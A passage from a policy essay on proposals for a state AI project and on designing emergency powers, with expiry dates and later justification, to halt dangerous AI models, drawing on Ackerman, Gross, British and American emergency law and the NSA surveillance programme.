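But debate could have changed the timing and the terms. The design under discussion didn't work, and physicists didn't find one that did until 1951. More reviewers might have noticed sooner how shaky the first design was. Herbert York, who later directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued that the United States could safely have waited to see what the Soviets did, since it had many more ordinary atomic bombs than they had. He published this argument in the 1970s, but it needed to be heard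 before January 1950.

### Proposals for an AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped bring the Manhattan Project into the debate about AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no startup could handle *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability. He expected Congress to vote enormous sums for the project, so he wasn't predicting one hidden from legislators.

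Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first. The commission made its case to Congress and in public, unlike the officials who started the atomic bomb project in secret in 1942. However, multiyear contracts would give Congress fewer opportunities to reconsider the program.

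The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". Another critic, in the forum essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, asks what the United States could stop China from copying. According to the essay, the bomb is one of the few weapons with a single step that is very hard to reproduce. To keep most military technology secret, a country would have to control a whole industry. Clever software built around a model is unlikely to be the hard step, because a few engineers can rebuild it in months. Chips and giant data centres seem more likely candidates, but they are also the hardest to hide.

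Supporters reply that leaving development with the companies is worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this. If it is true, Chinese officials may read a company's findings before a congressional committee does, so the risk of spying is a poor reason to withhold those findings from the committee.

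Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has misdirected AI policy but is useful on one point. An American president can launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit this power. The head of an AI company likewise decides alone whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions. A state project would not obviously fix this, because it might only move the decision from a chief executive to a president, and Forethought's argument about coups applies to both of them.

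The government could also gain influence by buying shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 5 June that Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, which he called a "partnership". Three days later, the R Street Institute published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argued against any such control.

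### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the nearest thing to a state AI project in 2026, was public from its first day. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the two have little in common. The Department of Energy is connecting its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data so that scientists can use AI, and nobody has announced that the project will race to AGI. Its aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

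The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

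The mission's director, Darío Gil, also had to dispute reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. Whether or not the reports were right, his situation contrasts with Patterson's memo. The War Department moved money between budget lines for years with hardly a question from outside, while Gil faced questions within a year because the project was public and scientists who lose grants complain.

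But part of Genesis is secret. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, is to work on classified AI. This is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, since anyone can learn that the work exists. However, a public programme with a classified wing would be a convenient place to hide a larger project, and probably a better one than a secret site like the Manhattan Project's at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

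### Whether a state project would invite attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for a race to superintelligence also count against it. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If so, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Spying would help to prevent such an attack, because a rival that can steal the results can keep up without attacking. But the project would then fail to produce the lead it was meant to secure.

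They argue that a project could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. It might stay secret, which they think is unlikely. Rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. Or rivals might believe they can win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

They conclude that two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Some invented payoffs show how this works:

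| Our choice | Our payoff if the rival holds back | Our payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, our expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. We should hold back if *p* is at least one half. Inspections raise *p*, but suspicion that the other side has a hidden project lowers it, so secrecy can start a race that neither state wants.

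The result depends on the payoff of 3 for winning the race alone. If it were 5, higher than the 4 for mutual restraint, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman think it belongs below 4 because the winner might lose control of its own system, or lose its democracy to whoever commands that system. An official who considers both risks small will disagree, and game theory can't settle that disagreement. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

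Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from bidding for dominance. Each state would expect its rivals to cripple such an attempt, by hacking at first and by bombing data centres if necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the proposal, among other works, when it warns that an AI race could help tip a crisis over Taiwan into war. Deterrence works only if a rival can see the project and judge correctly how far along it is. A half-hidden project is the worst case, because the rival sees enough to be frightened but not enough to be reassured. American officials were in roughly that position when they overestimated the Soviet missile force.

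### What would give a secret AI project away

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project could stay secret, since outsiders could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Their question is whether China would notice, and a foreign intelligence service can gather more information than a newspaper or a backbench legislator. Their argument also applies much better to some projects than to others.

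If a company told the White House in confidence that its internal model could do most of the work of AI research, the president might order a new facility or use the company's existing one. The Manhattan Project had to build new facilities because no atomic bomb factory existed in 1942.

| Sign | A new government facility | A company's existing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Tens of billions of dollars | Little at first; it could pass for an ordinary classified contract |
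| Electricity | Perhaps a gigawatt, about what 800,000 American homes use | No change |
| Chips | Orders for hundreds of thousands, which suppliers and other buyers would notice | No new orders, though customers might find the company short of capacity |
| Hiring | Well-known researchers disappear from their jobs | Staff apply for security clearances, stop publishing or resign |

A new facility would be hard to hide. Private researchers already track large data centres on satellite photographs, and a DX rating would alert every supplier who received an order. The money might be the easiest part to conceal. The Manhattan Project cost around $30 billion in today's dollars, at Statecraft's conversion rate. Current law lets the Pentagon limit briefings on its most sensitive programmes to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee, hardly more legislators than were told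 about the Manhattan Project in 1944.

The second column is more worrying, and confidential reports make it easier to reach. Officials learn from a report which company has something worth taking over, and the company has already agreed to talk in private. Few people need to know at the start. If each insider had a one in a thousand chance of leaking each year, a group of 50 would have a 5% chance of a leak within a year (1 − 0.999^50), while a group of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. Groves kept his secret among some 120,000 workers only because most of them had no idea what they were making. An AI company's engineers would be much harder to fool about what their model can do.

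Such an arrangement could therefore remain secret for months, possibly longer. It would become harder to hide as it grew, and the first sign might well be a change in staffing. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and the leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers. If a company suddenly barred all of them from its best model without a public order like Lutnick's to explain it, their colleagues would start asking why.

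## Emergency powers that expire and must be justified afterwards

Officials who learn of a dangerous model want to act immediately, while their critics want someone to be able to stop them. A law can largely satisfy both by giving officials an *emergency power*, which is legal authority to act in a crisis without the usual procedure, and attaching two conditions. Officials can act at once, even in secret, but the action lapses on an *expiry date* unless somebody renews it. They must also provide a *later justification*, which is an explanation of the decision to a body that can reject it. Lutnick's June letter met neither condition. It applied until further notice, and nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree to it.

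### The parts of an expiring power

If Congress wanted to let the Commerce Department halt a frontier model based on a confidential report, the law would need seven parts.

| Part | A possible rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test shows that the model could help cause mass harm, and a second laboratory repeats the result within a week | Officials treating anything they dislike as an emergency |
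| Who declares | The commerce secretary signs the order, but only after the government's testers certify the finding | One person both announcing the danger and gaining the power |
| Permitted measures | The secretary can stop people using or copying the model, but can't take its weights | A halt turning into a takeover |
| Clock | Ten days | A temporary order lasting for years because nobody gets round to ending it |
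| Who votes on renewal | A committee of Congress with members from both parties | Officials renewing their own orders |
| When officials publish reasons | They announce the order at once and give full reasons within six months | Officials using secrecy to hide a mistake |
| What happens if the justification fails | The model returns, the government compensates the developer and officials may not use what they learned | Officials keeping the benefits of an unjustified order |

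The parts depend on one another. A ten-day limit achieves little if the secretary can sign a new order on the eleventh day, and a committee's refusal does not help much once officials have copied the weights.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose in a crisis that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator for up to six months. The consul who made the appointment couldn't choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them broke the six-month limit.

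How long an emergency power should last before it needs renewal depends on the measure. When Ackerman wrote, Canada's Emergencies Act gave the government 30 days between votes for a threat to public order, 60 for an international emergency, 90 for a natural disaster and 120 for a war. Similarly, a halt order might get ten days and a state AI project ninety, because nobody can build a data centre under authority that must be renewed every ten days.

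It also matters which decision lapses. Emergency powers usually restrict people, who regain their freedom when the powers lapse. If a halt order lapses, the model goes back into use, which is good only if the model is safe. But Congress could also make permissions expire. If officials privately agreed to let a company keep using a dangerous model in-house, their agreement would then lapse after ten days and the company would have to stop. Permissions probably need an expiry date more than halt orders do, because a mistaken permission can be much harder to reverse than a mistaken halt.

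### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of September 2001, Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack produced lasting repressive laws and the next attack produced more. He didn't think a frightened public would accept strict protection of every right at all times. He proposed a short state of emergency in which the government could detain suspects on less evidence than usual, to prevent a second attack and reassure people that it was in control. Each renewal would need more votes than the last.

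| Who must agree | How long the emergency then lasts | Votes against that would end it, in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if it isn't | – |
| A simple majority | Two or three months | 50 |
| 60% | Two months | 41 |
| 70% | Two months | 31 |
| 80% | Two months, and the same again after each later vote | 21 |

After about seven months, 21 of 100 members could end the emergency. Under the one-week version of this timetable, Lutnick would have needed a majority in Congress by 19 June, 11 days before he withdrew the controls.

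Ackerman expects the later votes to influence behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers mildly. The governing party can't easily campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency continues only with its opponents' consent. A legislator who fears looking weak can vote yes twice, then say the situation has improved and vote no.

His proposal would also stop a government that lost the vote at 80% from declaring a new emergency the next day with a bare majority. The threshold for a new declaration would fall in steps, to 70% after two months, then to 60% and 50%.

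South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months, after which each extension needs 60%. Ackerman welcomed this but thought it needed more steps, because the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's support. Poland's constitution is stricter, allowing 90 days and a single extension of 60. Ackerman thought this went too far, since a government still facing a real danger on day 151 would be tempted to break the law.

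Legislators need good information to vote well, so Ackerman would give the opposition the chair and a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. These committees would get immediate access to all documents and decide what to tell other people. They would report to the whole legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report.

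### Where the rising majorities would fit AI badly

Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack that killed many people. He rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always have alarming, top-secret reports, and outsiders can't tell whether the latest one is different. A confidential report about an AI model is the kind of evidence he didn't trust. But under his rule, officials who learned that a model could poison a city's water couldn't declare an emergency until people had died. An AI law would need an earlier trigger, and a repeated test is a fairly good candidate because outsiders can check it more easily than a spy's report.

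He was also thinking of occasional attacks, and admitted that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks were constant. When he wrote, Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its founding. AI could present the same difficulty, because a dangerous capability doesn't fade as panic does. Other developers copy it, and eventually people can download it. The requirement for rising majorities might then end the emergency on schedule while the danger was still growing. The best reply is that a lasting danger calls for an ordinary law, and that the time limit is partly a deadline for legislators, who can pass one within seven months.

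The 80% threshold is harder to defend for a halt order. Ackerman chose it for detention without trial, where a small minority can free people by ending the emergency. With a halt order, 21 senators voting against renewal could put a dangerous model back into use, and its developer would need to lobby only them. Simple majorities, with a vote every few weeks, would be safer for halt orders. The higher thresholds suit secret permissions and state AI projects much better, because a lapse stops something that may be hard to reverse later.

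Majorities may also approve whatever a frightened government has done. Ackerman concedes that the first vote is almost certain to succeed and relies on the later ones. But he accepts that Americans wouldn't amend their constitution for his scheme, and suggests putting much of it in a statute instead. A later Congress could amend that statute through ordinary procedure, so a determined majority might remove the 80% rule just when it began to matter.

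Some lawyers reject special emergency regimes altogether. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) open *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* by complaining that it had become fashionable to talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. One worry about any such regime is that it gives officials a reason to describe an ordinary problem as an emergency, which they could easily do with a company's unwelcome test result.

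### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, takes nearly the opposite approach to Ackerman's. Oren Gross, also a law professor, worries that powers written for a crisis gradually become part of normal law. He would rather leave the law alone and have officials break it when they must. His *extra-legal measures model* works like this:

1. The law contains no special exception for the emergency at hand.
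2. An official becomes convinced that only an illegal act will prevent a disaster, and goes ahead.
3. She admits openly what she did, that it was illegal, and why she thought it necessary.
4. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. It might approve through a pardon or a new law, or by re-electing her. If it disapproves, she may lose her job, pay damages or go to prison.

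The official doesn't know at the second step how the fourth will turn out. Gross sees this uncertainty as an advantage because it makes breaking the law risky. That gives officials who merely find the law inconvenient a good reason to obey it, though someone who is sure of the danger may still take the risk.

Lutnick claimed that export law already gave him the power to issue the June order, so lawyers spent weeks arguing about whether a chat with Fable was an export. Under Gross's approach, an official who doubted that the law reached so far would have said so, explained the danger and asked Congress to approve what he had done. Congress could then have debated whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the order. The definition of an export would also have stayed the same, instead of widening slightly for the next secretary to use.

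Gross's model sets no time limit, so an illegal measure can continue until somebody objects. It is also very vulnerable to secrecy. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the public will reject what she did and punish her if she confesses. If she keeps quiet and has a 10% chance of exposure, her risk of punishment falls to 5%. The punishment after exposure would have to be ten times as heavy to remove the advantage of hiding. If she ordered something secret on classified evidence, she can also tell herself, perhaps correctly, that confessing would harm national security.

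### Acts of indemnity

Gross's fourth step has a long history. An *act of indemnity* is a statute that retroactively legalises an illegal act, or protects the people who committed it from punishment and lawsuits.

In September 1766, after a poor harvest and food riots, the British government banned exports of wheat. A statute allowed the exports, and Parliament wasn't due to meet until November. Some ministers then argued in Parliament that necessity had made the ban lawful. Lord Camden, the lord chancellor, called the ban at worst a "forty days' tyranny". Parliament disagreed with the ministers' argument, and declared in an act of indemnity that the law could not justify the ban but the public's need could. The act protected both the ministers who had advised the ban and the officials who had enforced it. So the ministers escaped punishment without establishing that the crown could suspend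 a statute whenever it thought this necessary.

Indemnity worked far less well in Jamaica. After a rising at Morant Bay in October 1865, Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law, and his forces killed more than 400 people and flogged hundreds. The island's legislature then passed an act of indemnity, which Eyre himself approved as governor. Alexander Phillips, whom the authorities had imprisoned and flogged, sued Eyre in England, but the courts held in *Phillips v Eyre* (1870) that the act barred his claim.

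The Jamaican legislators had shared Governor Eyre's fear, and hardly any of the people who suffered could vote for them. Eyre also helped to grant his own indemnity, whereas the Romans didn't let a consul appoint himself dictator. Even a refusal to indemnify him would have come too late for the people already killed.

A law that forgives an official can still compensate the people the official harmed. Ackerman wanted the state to pay every innocent person it detained in an emergency, and Canada's Emergencies Act requires compensation for people injured by emergency measures. An AI law could protect an official who halted a model in good faith and also require compensation for the developer if the finding behind the halt turned out to be wrong.

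### The British statute, clause by clause

The United Kingdom replaced some of this improvisation with standing rules. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary laws called emergency regulations. In its July 2026 consultation, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes these powers as a last resort. The main clauses are these:

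- *Trigger (sections 19 and 21).* An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to welfare includes deaths and disruption to supplies of money, water or energy, to communications or to health services. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and the need for regulations must be urgent.
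- *Who declares (section 20).* The monarch acts on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can act alone. Whoever makes the regulations must state what the emergency is and declare that they are proportionate and respect human rights.
- *Permitted measures (sections 22 and 23).* The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property, banning activities and overriding other laws. They can't conscript people, ban strikes, create offences that carry more than three months in prison, or change the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself.
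- *Clock (section 26).* Regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if they specify an earlier date.
- *Who votes (sections 27 and 28).* A minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and the Houses can also amend or end them. If either House is away for more than five days, it has to come back.
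- *If the justification fails (sections 26 and 27).* The regulations lapse. Whatever officials have already done under them stands, and ministers may make new ones.

Suppose a minister makes regulations on 3 August, when Parliament is on holiday. Both Houses must meet by 7 August. If the minister presents the regulations that day, they lapse at the end of 13 August unless both Houses approve them. With approval they last until the end of 1 September.

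A dangerous AI model could probably meet the trigger, because the Act covers situations that *may* cause disruption to water supplies or hospitals. A minister could then order a British data centre to stop running the model, or seize the computers. Both Houses of Parliament would have to give their approval within days, which is a serious check because governments often lack a majority in the House of Lords.

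These limits do little to prevent repeated renewals or reverse actions already taken. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), a record of the Commons committee that examined the bill, one member said that a government with a majority would normally expect approval. Opponents of repeated extensions wanted to require a full Act of Parliament after the first period. The final statute has no such rule, so a government that keeps its majorities can make the same regulations again every 30 days. If a minister used the first week to copy a company's model, the lapse of the regulations wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to delete the copy.

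### Surveillance first, a judge within days

The United States has a much narrower emergency power that was designed for secret work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires officials to get an order from a special court before they wiretap suspected foreign agents inside the country. The court sits in secret. An emergency clause, whose opening conditions CustomsMobile reproduces, allows the wiretap to come first:

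1. The attorney general reasonably determines that there is an emergency, that officials can't get an order in time, and that the facts would justify one.
2. When she authorises the wiretap, she or somebody acting for her tells a judge of the court.
3. She applies to the court for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at the latest.
4. Without an order, the wiretap must stop after seven days, or earlier if the judge refuses the application or officials have obtained the information they wanted.
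5. If the court never issues an order, the government can't use the results in trials or other official proceedings. It also can't use information about Americans in other ways without their consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

In an emergency, officials can go to the judge later, but they still have to meet the same standard. This is valuable because claiming an emergency gains them only time. An AI law could likewise require the same evidence for an overnight halt as for an ordinary one, though Congress would first have to decide what the ordinary standard is.

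The fifth step goes further than the British Act, since officials lose much of the benefit of a wiretap they can't justify. The equivalent for AI would be to require officials to delete copied weights and ban them from using results obtained from the model. The ban would be hard to enforce if officials had learned a training method, because they can't unlearn it.

Deadlines like this tend to get longer. Congress set the original one at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The judge also normally hears only from the government, since telling the target would defeat the purpose. A halt order is better in this respect, because the company already knows about it and can argue against it in a closed hearing.

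### When nobody knows that the clock is running

An expiry date on an emergency order constrains officials only if someone is keeping track of it. If the people who could refuse to renew the order don't know it exists, the date can pass without anyone checking whether officials have stopped acting under the order.

Ackerman's scheme largely avoids this problem because his emergencies begin with an attack that everyone has seen. An emergency based on a confidential report has no such public beginning. His committees would have a right to every document about the emergency, but they could use that right only if they knew the emergency existed. The committee that Harry Truman ran during the Second World War, which Ackerman praises as an example of vigorous oversight, stopped asking about the atomic bomb factories at the secretary of war's request.

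British ministers can't keep emergency regulations from Parliament, because they have to present them for a vote. But the regulations may let a minister give further *directions*, even by word of mouth, and Parliament doesn't vote on those. It could therefore approve a power to halt AI models without learning which model a minister had halted. This is tolerable if members know that directions exist and somebody they trust can see them. In 2004 the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed a similar safeguard. He wanted a committee of privy counsellors, senior figures who can receive secret briefings, to check emergency regulations first (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). Its membership would have matched the balance of parties in the Commons, so a government with a majority would usually have controlled it. Ackerman's opposition-led committee would be a stronger check.

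The American surveillance clause deals with secrecy most directly. It requires officials to tell a judge when they act, so the judge knows that an application is due within seven days. An AI law could require officials to notify a judge or the leaders of an opposition-led committee in the same way. Anyone notified wouldn't need the technical evidence immediately, but would know that an order existed and when it expired.

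Officials might still bypass the emergency procedure. After September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without using the surveillance statute, so the statute's emergency deadline never applied. A few judges and congressional leaders knew, but most of their colleagues learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

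A company under a halt order can help enforce the deadline, because it is losing money every day and will check whether the order has expired. The law could allow a developer to stop obeying after ten days unless it receives a certificate of renewal signed by the judge or the committee. The developer should also have a right to contact the committee on the first day, whatever the order says about confidentiality.

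An expiry date doesn't work for a private deal in which the president lets a company keep using a dangerous model and gets first use of the results. Both sides want the deal to continue, so neither has a reason to point out that it has expired. Congress could make such permissions invalid unless officials entered them in a numbered register that the committee could inspect, and protect employees who reported an unregistered one. It could also publish the number of orders and permissions in force each month. The US Code's surveillance chapter, in GovInfo's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2021), already provides for reports on electronic surveillance and for reports to congressional committees. An ordinary legislator could see from a monthly count that there was something to ask about, but the count would include only what officials had registered. Congress would still depend on employees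 being willing to report anything else.

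## How expiry dates and later justification have worked in practice

The United States has fifty years' experience of a law meant to make emergencies expire. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study the one national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950, and discovered that there were four. It also found more than 470 emergency powers scattered through federal law, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and put three limits on new ones:

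- An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.
- Each chamber of Congress meets every six months to consider a vote on ending it.
- Congress can end it at any time by a majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

### Emergencies that rarely end

The Preamble counted 48 emergencies in force in August 2025. A Senate report had counted 34 in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). President Trump declared two more in January 2026, about Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced another in August, about the electricity grid. The total is therefore about 50, allowing for a few that may have lapsed without announcement.

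The oldest US national emergency in effect was declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* still listed the emergency in June 2026, 46 years after it was declared.

The yearly deadline only requires presidents to decide whether to keep their own powers, and they usually keep them. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions powers that President George W. Bush took in September 2001. She wrote that nobody decided the powers should be permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

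A few national emergencies have expired. One expired in 2013, but President Obama had declared a new one in 2012 that protected the same Russian property. Another, about Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. The Brennan Center could spot this lapse because the renewal notices are public.

Presidents have also used emergencies to get around other expiry dates. When Congress let the old, temporary export control law expire, presidents declared emergencies to keep its regulations going. The Brennan Center lists six declarations entitled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The last, from August 2001, kept the regulations in force for 17 years, until Congress passed the permanent law that Lutnick used against Anthropic in 2026. Trump renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025, even though the permanent law was in place.

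Congress rarely held the six-monthly reviews of national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1979–80. It found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end any emergency after that until at least 2005. By February 2025, the Iran emergency alone should have been reviewed 90 times. Congress has come to treat the reviews as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty.

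The Supreme Court removed the third limit in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. It held that Congress can't change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and since then it has needed a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So a president and 34 senators can keep an emergency in force indefinitely. Under Ackerman's rising majorities, 21 members out of 100 could eventually end one.

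In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared on the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override the veto. Members had introduced 16 such resolutions by February 2025, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

House leaders have since found a way to avoid the vote. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, the House adopted rules in 2025 under which a day "shall not constitute a calendar day" for this purpose. The deadline therefore didn't arrive. The unofficial legislative site congress.wiki records a 200 to 198 vote to set aside a motion that would have forced action on an emergency about Brazil.

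At least until recently, presidents abused emergency powers less than the number of emergencies suggests. Most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreigners under one statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that earlier presidents seldom abused their other emergency powers, and *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) likewise found little abuse of them before 2019. But in the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the sanctions statute as any recent predecessor had issued in a whole presidency. The law had not changed, so the earlier restraint probably came from presidents' own habits.

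Courts have done somewhat better. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had imposed under the sanctions statute, but he kept most of them in place under other laws, according to The Business Times' *How Congress can give Americans what they want*. Courts have little to review when a power's only condition is that an emergency exists. Diamond's example is a waiver in the Defense Production Act that removes limits on how the president directs investment in domestic industry. Trump has used it for energy, and a president might also use it to pay for a state AI project without a new vote.

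### A secret programme renewed every 45 days

The National Emergencies Act requires presidents to publish their declarations, but the warrantless surveillance programme that President Bush authorised on 4 October 2001 was secret. Under it, the NSA intercepted calls and emails and collected phone and internet records in bulk. Each authorisation lasted about 45 days and the programme ran until early 2007, so Bush must have signed about 43 of them.

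Five inspectors general described the routine in a public report in July 2009:

1. CIA analysts summarised the current terrorist threats. At first they didn't know what the summary was for.
2. The head of the CIA signed it and recommended continuing.
3. A Justice Department lawyer checked that the threat was serious enough to make the surveillance reasonable under the Constitution.
4. The attorney general certified that the authorisation was lawful.
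5. The president signed it.

Everyone on this list worked for the president. For most of the first two years, John Yoo was the only person in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the programme, and he had written the opinions that justified it. The threat was also bound to look serious enough whenever the programme came up for renewal, because al-Qaeda never stopped wanting to attack.

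The renewals did expose a problem once. Yoo left in 2003, and the lawyers who took over his work concluded that part of the programme had no proper legal basis. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside the night before the deadline, and he refused as well. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. He agreed to change it only after Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign.

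Comey had something to refuse because Bush had authorised the programme for limited periods rather than permanently. But only one refusal is known in about 43 renewals, and it took new lawyers reading the file and senior officials willing to lose their jobs. If the same three officials renewed an AI permission every ten days, they would probably refuse no more often.

Congress was in a poor position to help because, until the exposure, officials mostly briefed the leaders of its two intelligence committees. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller said he couldn't evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. A senator told about an AI model's hacking skills under the same restrictions would have the same difficulty, so any notice to legislators should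 let them bring an expert.

The *New York Times* held its story about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance for more than a year at the Bush administration's request. After the story ran in December 2005, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the phone companies that had helped. In July 2008 Congress required judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had been told in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. This act of indemnity protected the companies but provided no compensation to the people whose communications the agency had collected.

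The same law ordered the inspectors general to write their report, which was the closest the programme came to a later justification. More than two years after the programme ended, they found that most intelligence officials had trouble naming cases in which the programme had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success.

Judges were not much better at checking renewals while the public didn't know about the collection. The secret surveillance court took over the approval of bulk phone records collection in May 2006, and by August 2013 fourteen of its judges had approved it 34 times. None of them wrote a full opinion explaining how the statute allowed it until that month, two months after Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. An appeals court decided in May 2015 that the statute didn't allow it. The statute had an expiry date, and it lapsed on 1 June because the Senate couldn't agree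 on a renewal. A new law ended the bulk collection the next day. Congress had renewed the statute several times before, so the expiry date seems to have become an effective check once the public knew what Congress was renewing.

### Disasters, terrorism and the pandemic

The two American cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they may not be typical. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied a more representative sample. They scored the emergency provisions of constitutions around the world by how easily an executive can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. In *Emergencies* (2022), they compared what happened after natural disasters in more than a hundred countries from 1990 onwards, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

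Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, the opposite of what they expected. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the likeliest explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power. Another possible explanation is that badly run countries tend to have both strong emergency powers and weak buildings, which statistical controls may not fully remove. The study doesn't isolate the effect of an expiry date, but it makes it harder to assume that officials with fewer constraints will handle a crisis better.

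Amanda Edgell and colleagues, in *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), tracked 144 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including emergency measures without a time limit and restrictions on the legislature. Countries with more violations didn't report fewer Covid-19 deaths, even though repressive governments probably undercounted their dead. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed governments' responses to the pandemic for *The Bound Executive* (2021) and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments restrained executives more often than Posner and Vermeule's theory predicts.

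Expiry dates have sometimes worked as planned, though officials often had another power to fall back on.

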